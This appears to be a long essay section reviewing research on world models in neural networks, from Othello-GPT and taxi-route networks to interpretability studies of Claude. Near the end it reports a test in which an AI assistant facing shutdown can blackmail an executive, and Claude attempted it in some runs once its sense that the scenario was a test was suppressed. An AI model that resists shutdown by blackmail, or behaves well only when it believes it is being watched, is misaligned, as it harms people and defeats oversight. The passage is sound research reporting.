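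Her comparison also supports the other side. Gupta and Pruthi count the geocentric model with its epicycles among the world models that people have had in their minds. Its state was the positions of the circles, its transition was their steady turning, and people could use it to predict where Mars would be the next year. It was also much shorter than a table of observations. The modular-addition network, which adds up rotations at several speeds, resembles epicycles more closely than Othello-GPT's rules do.

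Othello-GPT could fail on a ten-by-ten board even if it had learned a general rule, because it has one token for each of its 60 playable squares and none for the added squares. A handwritten program with the board size fixed at eight would fail too, even though its rule is general. A fairer test would add tokens for the new squares and measure how much more training the network needed. A network with a general rule might need only a few games, but one with separate rules for particular squares would have to learn hundreds more.

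Scott Alexander thinks people's own world models are only messy approximations. This suggests another answer to Mitchell, because if a patchwork of heuristics didn't count as a world model, people wouldn't have one either. To support his view, he gave a five-year-old the same reasoning questions that Marcus had given GPT-3. She got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. Nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she had no model of the world. Alexander thinks the brain starts with simple pattern-matching and develops something like formal logic as it builds up more layers of abstraction.

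Alexander's argument shows that making mistakes is not enough to disqualify a system, although similar scores do not show that two systems work in similar ways, and one child is a small sample. Mitchell herself thinks people probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics. She suggests that people need abstraction because their memory, speed and energy are limited, whereas a large network has room for an enormous number of special rules. On this view, the two sides disagree about how much of each is used. Someone who has played Othello can start on a ten-by-ten board after a sentence of explanation, which suggests that at least part of what they know about the game is general, but nobody has shown the same of Othello-GPT.

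### A real board with a patchwork update

A network can have a real representation of the board even if it updates that representation with many separate rules. A harbour office might track ships on a chart using radio calls, sightings and guesses about the tide, some of them wrong. The chart would still represent the harbour if the office corrected it often enough and pilots steered by it.

Othello-GPT seems to work this way. The rule about A4 changes the internal board, and later neurons respond to that board. Singh and colleagues found that their trees predicted neurons about as well from the board decoded from the network as from the true board. The earlier edits showed that predicted moves depend on the internal board.

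The board representation may be more compact than the process that updates it. An ordinary linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three labels on 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that reads the board by combining one vector for each square with one for each label. It was 99 per cent accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. The square vectors reflected the board's rows and columns, although the training data did not describe either. Edits based on this probe produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, though Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths for each position.

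Less than half of the saving comes from structure shared between squares. A probe needs only two independent directions per square to choose among three labels, so an ordinary linear probe could work with 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 numbers. The new probe uses about 14 per cent fewer, and it still needs 52 numbers to tell 64 squares apart. The layout of the squares is better evidence that the network has captured something about the board as a whole, but the network's description of the board is only moderately compact.

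Li and colleagues require a world model only to represent the state, which Othello-GPT does. If a world model must also contain a short general rule for how the state changes, the modular-addition network qualifies but the known parts of Othello-GPT do not. Individual rules in Othello-GPT are about as easy to explain as the modular-addition network's circle, so being explainable piece by piece does not make a model compact. Having many separate rules is a bigger problem for the engineering version of the explainability claim. Someone who wants a guarantee about the modular-addition network can reason from one formula, but for Othello-GPT they would have to check how thousands of fallible rules combine in positions that no training game contained.

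## Judging a world model from behaviour alone

An experimenter can find out how well Othello-GPT's rules work together without tracing them. She can test the network's moves in many positions and credit it with a world model if they all fit the same board. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly held that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. The behavioural approach needs only inputs and outputs, so researchers can use it on commercial language models whose weights are secret. It is incompatible with the constitutive version of the explainability claim, because a system could pass every test even if nobody could inspect or explain its internal structure. But a tic-tac-toe table can give every board correctly without a model of the game, so a behavioural test has to measure more than correct predictions.

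### Different routes to the same corner

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests for any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite number of states and a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or rejects the token as illegal. Examples include Othello, with boards as states and moves as tokens, and a street map, with corners as states and turns as tokens.

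Researchers had often checked only whether a network's most probable next token was legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if it accepts exactly the legal tokens after every sequence. But a network that comes very close to this may have recovered almost nothing. In their example, players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh keeps no record of the board, but its choice is still legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

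A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s suggests a harder test. If two sequences lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states of the smallest automaton that fits the world, some continuation is legal after only one of them. That continuation may be long, so a test that checks only the next token can miss it.

A map with six corners shows how this works:

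| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| South | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Two-way streets join every pair of neighbouring corners except 3 and 6. A driver can get from corner 1 to corner 5 by going east and then south, or south and then east. A network with a correct map would accept the same continuations after either route. If it accepts a turn north after only one of them, it makes a compression error, because it treats two routes to the same corner as different states. Its most probable next turn could still be legal after both routes.

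Corners 3 and 6 test whether the network can tell states apart. The only legal turn from either is west, so the next turn alone cannot distinguish them. But "west, south" and "west, west, south" are both legal from corner 3 and illegal from corner 6. Suppose the network accepts both sequences after a route to corner 3, but after a route to corner 6 it rejects "west, west, south" and wrongly accepts "west, south". It has found one of the two differences, so its distinction recall is 0.5. Suppose it also accepts "west, west, west" after the route to corner 3 but not after the route to corner 6. This sequence leads off the map from either corner, so one of the two differences in what the network accepts is false, and its distinction precision is also 0.5. In a compression test every difference is false, so a pair of routes scores 1 if the network accepts the same sequences after both and 0 if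 it does not.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them as lists of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes after random changes to the distances to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes the networks produced for new trips were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

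| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Probing and behavioural tests gave different results for the network trained on random walks. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the network's activations almost perfectly, but for half the states tested, the continuations the network accepted depended on the route taken to reach them.

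In the compression test, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route in each pair and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1 per cent after the other route. The test is strict, because a single failure counted as failure for the pair. If each continuation has 50 turns, the network has 1,500 chances to fail on each pair, and one that passed each check 99.95 per cent of the time would pass on less than half of the pairs. But if the failures were rare and scattered, the score would depend heavily on the number of samples, and Vafa and colleagues report that it did not. The failures therefore seem to be concentrated in particular places. For example, the network trained on shortest routes did worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

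To visualise the errors, they drew the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. For the network trained on random walks, the map had streets labelled north-west that set off towards the east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. They then randomly corrupted correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map drawn from these was much closer to the real one. The network's errors were therefore not random departures from an accurate map, although the false streets come from the drawing procedure and need not correspond to anything in the network.

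Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks with detours, replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. With 1 per cent of turns replaced at random, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, it did so 8 per cent of the time. They attribute this fragility to an incoherent map. However, the network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half its turns were random detours, although it had failed half the compression tests and its map was full of flyovers. A map that is incoherent by this measure can therefore still be good enough for a harder task than the original. The other two networks had also never seen a driver leave a sensible route during training, so detours put them in unfamiliar situations as well as exposing gaps in their maps.

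### Othello games and seating puzzles

The two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained gave very different results:

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When a tenth of each network's moves were replaced at random, the network trained on random games still completed 97 per cent of games legally, while the one trained on human games completed 5 per cent. The internal evidence agrees with this result, since researchers had the most success reading and editing the board inside the first network and less success with the second. But the first network also seems to update its board with many fallible rules, so near-perfect scores do not show that a network has a compact rule.

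The other network's score of 0.00 may exaggerate what it lacks. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board allow the same legal moves, but they may suggest players of different skill. Karvonen's chess network represented a player's skill and used it to predict moves. If one opening suggests a strong player and another a weak one, a good predictor of human play should give a blunder a different probability after each. The test counts this difference as a compression error if the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of 1 per cent.

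Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to language models. Three people sit in three seats, and each statement, such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C", rules out some arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was only 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. In one case, two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, but GPT-4 judged a further statement possible after one set and impossible after the other. These results show that a model can solve a puzzle without judging its intermediate states consistently. The study's text reports compression precision of 40 per cent or less for every model, though its table gives 0.53 for the largest Qwen model. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

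### Separating meaning from wording

An all-or-nothing test suits a map, but two answers to an open question are rarely identical. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, measure consistency by degree. They treat what the user wants to know as a hidden state and the wording of the prompt as an observation of it. If *v* is the value of an answer, they divide its variance into three parts:

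Var(*v*) = variance between intents + variance between wordings of one intent + variance between answers to one wording

Suppose someone asks a model how long two journeys take, wording each question in two ways. The model's average answers to the two wordings are 4 and 6 hours for one journey, and 9 and 11 hours for the other. Repeated answers to the same wording have a variance of 1. The journeys average 5 and 10 hours, so the variance between journeys is 6.25. The variance between wordings of the same question is 1, which makes the total variance 8.25. The journey accounts for 76 per cent of that total, the wording for 12 per cent and chance for 12 per cent.

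Kunievsky and Evans reworded prompts by translating them through several languages and back into English. They tested five models from the Llama and Gemma families on questions about health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning. Intent usually accounted for more of the variance in larger models' answers, but the gains were uneven and often modest. Wording also accounted for more of the variance in larger models. Both shares can rise because the share due to chance falls.

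They connect their measure with world models but claim only that it tests whether a model recognises the hidden state, not whether its answers are true. A model that represented the world wrongly but consistently would score well. Their definition of intent also differs from the state of the world, since they count a question about a coin toss and one about the sign of a random number as the same intent if both should produce "1" half the time and "0" otherwise. The measure therefore shows whether a model responds to a question's intent rather than its wording, which a world model would help it to do, but it gives little evidence about what the model represents.

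### Good orbits and bad gravity

A network might behave consistently on its original task and make no use of its world model when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Despite the name, it does not read activations. An inductive bias is a tendency to extrapolate in one way when the data allow several. The test has four steps:

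1. Choose a world model, such as the rules of Othello, and create a small dataset in which the label depends only on the state. For example, toss a coin for each board and give the result to every list of moves that leads to it.
2. Train a copy of the network further on this dataset.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many datasets, and check whether the copies give the same label to inputs that share a state and tend to give different labels to inputs that do not.

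Vafa and colleagues' main example is a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an *R*² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

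They also trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so it did not depend on distance at all. A simple method with access to the true state gave predictions from which the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

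These formulas make the failure look stranger than it was. The search could combine sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and when predictions are poor it will find some odd combination that fits them. A cosine of a cosine in the formula doesn't mean the network calculated one. A more serious objection is that a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit, so positions reveal very little about a planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the correct force at two moments in each test orbit, which left mainly the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it did no better.

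On Othello, their conclusion that networks do not use the board for new tasks is too strong. Training a transformer on game records did not improve its score for treating identical boards alike, which was 0.70 with the training and 0.71 without. Its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62. However, in the same study, networks also learned to report facts about the board, such as which player had more tiles. There the transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, compared with 75.4 per cent if it had not, so it evidently used something it had already learned about the board.

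Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks tend to group together boards with the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling apart different boards that allowed the same moves, and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. When they trained another network to write out the whole board, it often got tiles wrong but drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. This is still a coarse kind of world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose, and predicting the next move requires only the properties that determine which moves are legal. An agent that needed to know who was winning would need a more detailed model.

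### Changing the training or the measurement

Two studies from February 2026 reply to the result on gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the result to the way the network was trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a linear read-out recovered the coordinates from the trained network's token vectors with an *R*² of only 0.86, and without accurate coordinates the network could hardly calculate a planet's distance from the sun.

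Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned not to let small errors grow. They also varied how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an *R*² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, the probes recovered the force with an *R*² of 0.999, and the dimensions with about 0.9. The researchers call the network with the long memory Keplerian, because it seems to fit a curve to the whole orbit, and the one with the short memory Newtonian.

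Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. If **r**ₜ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step *t*, and Δ is a short time between steps, then approximately

**r**ₜ₊₁ = 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − Δ²*GM***r**ₜ/|**r**ₜ|³

where *M* is the mass of the sun. The last term is the effect of gravity. A network limited to two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, so it has to calculate something like this term.

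The equation also weakens the evidence from the probes. It makes each component of the force roughly a weighted sum of the next position and the two before it. A linear probe can therefore read those components from any network that predicts the next position very accurately and keeps its inputs, however the network makes the prediction. This reasoning does not extend to the magnitude of the force, which Liu and colleagues also decoded. Their task was also easier, with one planet, one time step and a sun of fixed mass. They did not repeat the behavioural test, and they only speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar conditions. The Keplerian network predicted better on the orbits they tested, so the training objective would not favour Newton's method in a network with a long memory.

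In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the further training in Vafa and colleagues' test damages the representations it is supposed to reveal. In a replication with a transformer of the same size, they fitted a linear probe to the unchanged network. The probe's predictions of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After further training of the whole network, the correlation was 0.05.

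Internò and colleagues also found that, after the further training, the network's later layers had lost some of their information about speed and distance but kept their information about mass. Every star in the small dataset used for this training had the same mass, while the original data had covered a wide range. The researchers think the network learned shortcuts that worked for such narrow data and overwrote more general knowledge.

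Further training can also mislead in the opposite direction. In a simulation of a supernova, the original networks predicted badly, and probes on their unchanged activations found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy. After full retraining, the correlation with the correct energy rose to 0.71, because the network had learned to predict the energy from the labelled examples used in retraining.

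This objection is a good one if the question is what the original network represented. It is less damaging if the question is whether people can build on what the network has learned, because further training is a common way to adapt a network to a new task, and here it failed. Internò and colleagues' result is only approximate. Their probe's predictions were off by an average of 24.5 per cent, and the formula they recovered had a leftover term in distance and mass as well as an inverse-square term. The network seems to have contained rough information about gravity, but it did not use that information when it was trained on a few examples of forces.

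### Illegal moves

Marcus draws a stronger conclusion from errors. His argument about chess can be put as follows:

1. A system that keeps a stable, up-to-date model of the board does not make illegal moves.
2. Language models make illegal moves, although their training data include the rules and a great many games.
3. Therefore, language models do not keep such a model of the board.

Karvonen's larger chess network is a counterexample to the opening premise, unless "stable" means perfect. Of its moves, 0.2 per cent were illegal, so if its errors were independent, it would make at least one illegal move in about 8 per cent of games in which it played 40 moves. Yet probes and edits showed that it represents the board and uses that representation, so it must sometimes represent the board incorrectly or use the representation incorrectly.

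Marcus can reply that his definition requires a world model to be stable, and a system that often loses track of the board does not have a stable one. But these errors would not show that the system has no representation of the board at all.

The pattern of the errors is more informative than the fact that they occur. Suppose a language model moves a bishop that its opponent captured five moves earlier. If the model represents a board with the bishop still on it, its other moves should also fit that board. It might defend the missing bishop or avoid moving another piece onto the bishop's square. If it has only learned which moves tend to follow which, its mistakes need not fit any single board. The corrupted routes through Manhattan similarly showed what errors would look like if the underlying map were accurate.

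Marcus wrote in 2025, so his examples cannot show how often the language models of late 2026 break the rules of chess. A lower rate would weaken his second premise, but it wouldn't prove that the models represent the board internally. The program with no information about its seven columns also almost never makes an illegal move, and a language model that checks its moves with chess software relies on that software's representation of the board.

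### Every good regulator

Some theorists have tried to prove that successful behaviour requires a model. The best-known attempt is a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady while a system around it changes. Conant and Ashby measure its success by the entropy of the outcome,

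*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible outcome. The entropy is zero if the outcome never varies.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators, meaning those that minimise the entropy of the outcome, always takes one fixed action for each state of the system. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states. For example, a lamp can regulate the light in a room. The room is pleasantly lit if the weather is bright and the lamp is off, or if the weather is dull and the lamp is on. It is glaring in bright weather with the lamp on, and dark in dull weather with the lamp off. If each kind of weather occurs half the time and the lamp switches at random, the entropy of the room's lighting is 1.5 bits. If the lamp is on exactly when the weather is dull, the entropy is zero.

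This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose the regulator can also close the shutters, which makes the room dark in any weather. Always closing them also gives an entropy of zero, and this policy counts as a function of the weather even though it carries no information about the weather. Entropy also does not depend on whether anyone wanted a dark room. The regulator in the theorem receives the state of the system directly, so a wire from a light sensor to the lamp would be enough, and the regulator does not have to work out or remember the weather. The theorem therefore does not show that a good regulator contains a world model in any of the senses that researchers dispute.

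### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and co-authors, avoids these weaknesses by considering agents that can pursue many different goals. It implies that if an agent does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals that take several steps, anyone who can observe its choices can work out an accurate model of how its environment changes. This applies even to agents trained without any component for predicting their environment, whose success had suggested that capable agents could do without a world model.

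The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the current state and be able to reach any state from any other. For every goal with up to *n* stages, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. An agent with *δ* = 0 is optimal, and one with *δ* = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent.

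The extraction works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, but the experimenter does not know this. She gives the agent a goal, which it meets if it turns left and the door then opens at most *k* times in ten presses, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than *k* times in ten presses. The direction the agent turns shows which result it acts as if it expects.

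| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | A perfect agent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at *k* = 7, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 7/10. An agent with *δ* = 0.5 may choose the worse bet if that bet's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It can therefore turn left at *k* = 6 or right at *k* = 7, but not left at 5 or right at 8. Its choices still place the probability between about 0.6 and 0.8. The experimenter can build a complete table of transitions by repeating the procedure for every state and action.

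Longer goals give better estimates. If *p* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For the door, with *δ* = 0.5 and goals of up to 1,001 stages, this comes to about 0.03.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which are good only at goals they can achieve in one step. Suppose such an agent wants the door to open immediately and can press either of two buttons. It presses the better one whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Its choices show which button is better but do not usefully narrow down either probability, and it could choose perfectly well without knowing them.

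The theorem requires the agent to do well at every goal, which is demanding because the goals include ones like making a door open at most six times out of ten. Few people would train a robot to do that, and an agent that fails at such tasks might still be very useful. The theorem also does not cover a network like Othello-GPT, which predicts moves but does not pursue goals it is given. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of its other conditions, extending the 2026 version to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random.

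### In the agent or only in its choices

The new title replaces "need" with "contain", but the proof uses only the agent's choices. It shows that those choices determine a model, which may not mean that the agent has one inside it. Economists face a similar question when they infer a shopper's utility function from what she buys, since she need not have calculated any utilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* likewise says that one can view even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model of the world.

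An experimenter could offer the same bets to a table that lists the best action for every goal and every history, and extract the door's probability from its answers. But nothing in the table represents that probability. The information is spread over separate rows for *k* = 5, *k* = 6 and so on, and only the experimenter's procedure combines them. In Li and colleagues' terms, much of the computation happens in the read-out.

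A trained network's limited size gives some reason to expect more than a lookup table. The number of possible goals grows very quickly with the number of stages, and a network with far fewer weights than goals cannot store a separate answer for each, so some of its internal structure must be used for many goals at once. That structure could still be a collection of heuristics, as in Othello-GPT, and need not include a single place that represents how likely the door is to open.

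The theorem is a partial counterexample to the evidential version of the explainability claim. People could have good grounds for saying that an agent's choices reflect accurate knowledge of its environment without being able to explain any of its activations. The extracted table may also give supporters of the engineering version some of what they want, since anyone can read it and check it for mistakes. But the table would be enormous for any realistic environment, and it describes only what the agent's choices imply about the world, not how the agent will choose when its goals conflict or its environment changes.

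To find out whether the model is also inside the agent, an experimenter would have to return to causal interventions. She could look for activations that correspond to the door's probability, edit them to represent 0.4 instead of 0.7, and offer the bets again. If that one edit moved the switching point from 7 to 4 and also changed the agent's plans for every other goal involving the door, a single internal representation would be guiding all those choices. To make the same changes in the table, she would have to edit the rows one at a time.

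## What has been found inside large language models

Most of the networks examined so far were small and had learned about one game, one map or one kind of sum. A general language model learns from text on many subjects, so it may represent each one less thoroughly. In June 2025 Marcus wrote that the Othello research was the only solid evidence he had seen that a generative AI system reliably maintains and uses a full model of anything even modestly complex. As far as he knew, nobody had systematically derived a world model anywhere else, including in more complicated games and open-ended settings.

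Marcus was already out of date about games. Karvonen had reported his chess experiments in 2024, and edits to that network's internal representation of the board did change its moves, though less precisely than in Othello. But the network had learned only from chess games, so the result is weak evidence about general language models. In a note to his essay, Marcus discusses a study of language models by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt. By his account, they argue that language models can encode a small set of simple propositions faithfully but do not decode them faithfully. If so, a language model can give a wrong answer even when its internal state is right. Marcus expected encoding to fail too with more propositions or more complicated ones, and suspected that changes over time would cause mistakes.

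### From Dallas to Austin

Three months before Marcus's essay, the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a detailed study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its small commercial models, arrives at particular answers. Single neurons are poorly suited to this analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that uses 30 million artificial units, called features, in place of the neurons. Only a small share of the features are active at once. Many have a recognisable meaning, which the researchers worked out by reading passages of text that activate them.

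The researchers drew an attribution graph for each prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how each feature influences other features and the answer. The graph leaves two parts of the calculation unexplained. It copies the original network's attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on earlier ones, and it includes "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The researchers then deleted nodes and arrows that had little effect on the answer and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

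Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas. The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote names of capitals, and together these promote "Austin". The graph also has arrows straight from Dallas to Austin.

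The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by editing Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

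If Claude had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, there would be no representation of Texas to replace with California. The edit is therefore good evidence that Claude represents the state and uses it to find the capital. This representation is like a map in Andreas's sense, because it lets Claude combine two stored facts into an answer it need not have stored. Nothing in the example changes over time, so it does not test whether Claude represents a transition.

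Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the network does. The researchers call the examples "existence proofs", meaning that they show a mechanism operates in certain contexts but do not guarantee that it operates in others.

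The estimate of a quarter depends on the method as well as on Claude. If the replacement model has no feature for a concept, the graph will have a gap even if Claude represents that concept, so the method's failure on the other prompts is not evidence that Claude lacks a model of their subjects. The low success rate matters more for the engineering version of the explainability claim. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding nothing dangerous in a language model with their methods would be only modest evidence that it was safe.

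### Swapping a spider for an ant

An attribution graph explains one prompt. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a language model uses for many purposes. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. For each layer ℓ they calculated

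*J*ℓ = the average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(layer ℓ)

where *h* is the list of activations at one position. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying *J*ℓ by the weights that turn the final layer into token scores gives one direction per token. If the activations lie strongly along the direction for "spider", they tend to make the network more likely to output "spider", now or later. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labels, and it picks out directions by their effects on the output.

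Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activations' values along the directions for "spider" and "ant" (if the values were 3 and 0.2, they became 0.2 and 3), left the rest of the activations unchanged and let the network finish. It answered 6. They tested 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, choosing replacements at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

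Swapping the unspoken concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that Claude uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This makes it less likely that the concept swap worked only because the direction for "spider" already included part of the answer "8".

The researchers also located the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that implied the same one. They split the resulting direction into a part made up of token directions and a remainder, then repeated the swaps on 90 prompts:

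| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 60 |
| The part made up of token directions | 61 |
| The remainder | 28 |
| The remainder, with the concept's token directions held fixed | 6 |

The part made up of token directions typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in the concept's direction, but it had most of the effect. When the researchers removed the ten strongest token directions at each position across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while sentiment classification hardly got worse. Performance on arithmetic problems fell less if Claude could write out its steps.

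If Claude has one representation of a country, the same edit to it should change the answers to different questions about that country. Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's representation of France with that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the answers for China. They tried similar swaps with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its token direction, so the researchers may have edited the wrong direction in some of those trials.

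These edits change which country or animal a question is about but leave what Claude represents about France or spiders unchanged. A harder test is to alter a fact and see whether everything that depends on it changes too. In earlier work on other models, the edit that made Sundar Pichai the head of Apple failed that test.

Some of the words that appear in the lens concern Claude's own situation. In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, it wrote this in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the edited runs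 it still declined to blackmail anyone, usually on ethical grounds. These results are evidence that Claude represents whether the events it reads about are real, and that this representation affects its behaviour.

The study shows that some of Claude's answers depend on concepts that people can name. It cannot show that most of Claude's representations are like this, because the lens finds only concepts with a one-token name. The strongest token directions together never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers also cannot make sense of some of the lens's output, and do not know whether it is noise or content they fail to recognise.

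The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related, and this limit matters more for world models. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not the relations between them. Gurnee and colleagues say that their method treats the contents as a flat collection of concepts, and that Claude may impose structure on them which the lens cannot detect. These relations are essential to describing a situation. "The apple is in Box 0 and the peach is in Box 1" contains the same concepts as the sentence with the fruits swapped, but describes a different situation.

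### Seven boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models, with 2, 13 and 70 billion weights, keep track of such relations as they change. Each test story lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

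A language model that updated a representation of all the boxes as it read should be able to locate every object by the end. For each of 100 objects, Tang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the final "the" to predict which box, if any, held the object. In the 13-billion-weight model, these probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects mentioned in the story, against about 12 per cent by chance. Other probes, which predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The activations also showed which objects the story had mentioned, but did not group them by box.

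The model also did not seem to apply the instructions one after another. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but both were readable at around the same layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel once the question makes clear which box matters.

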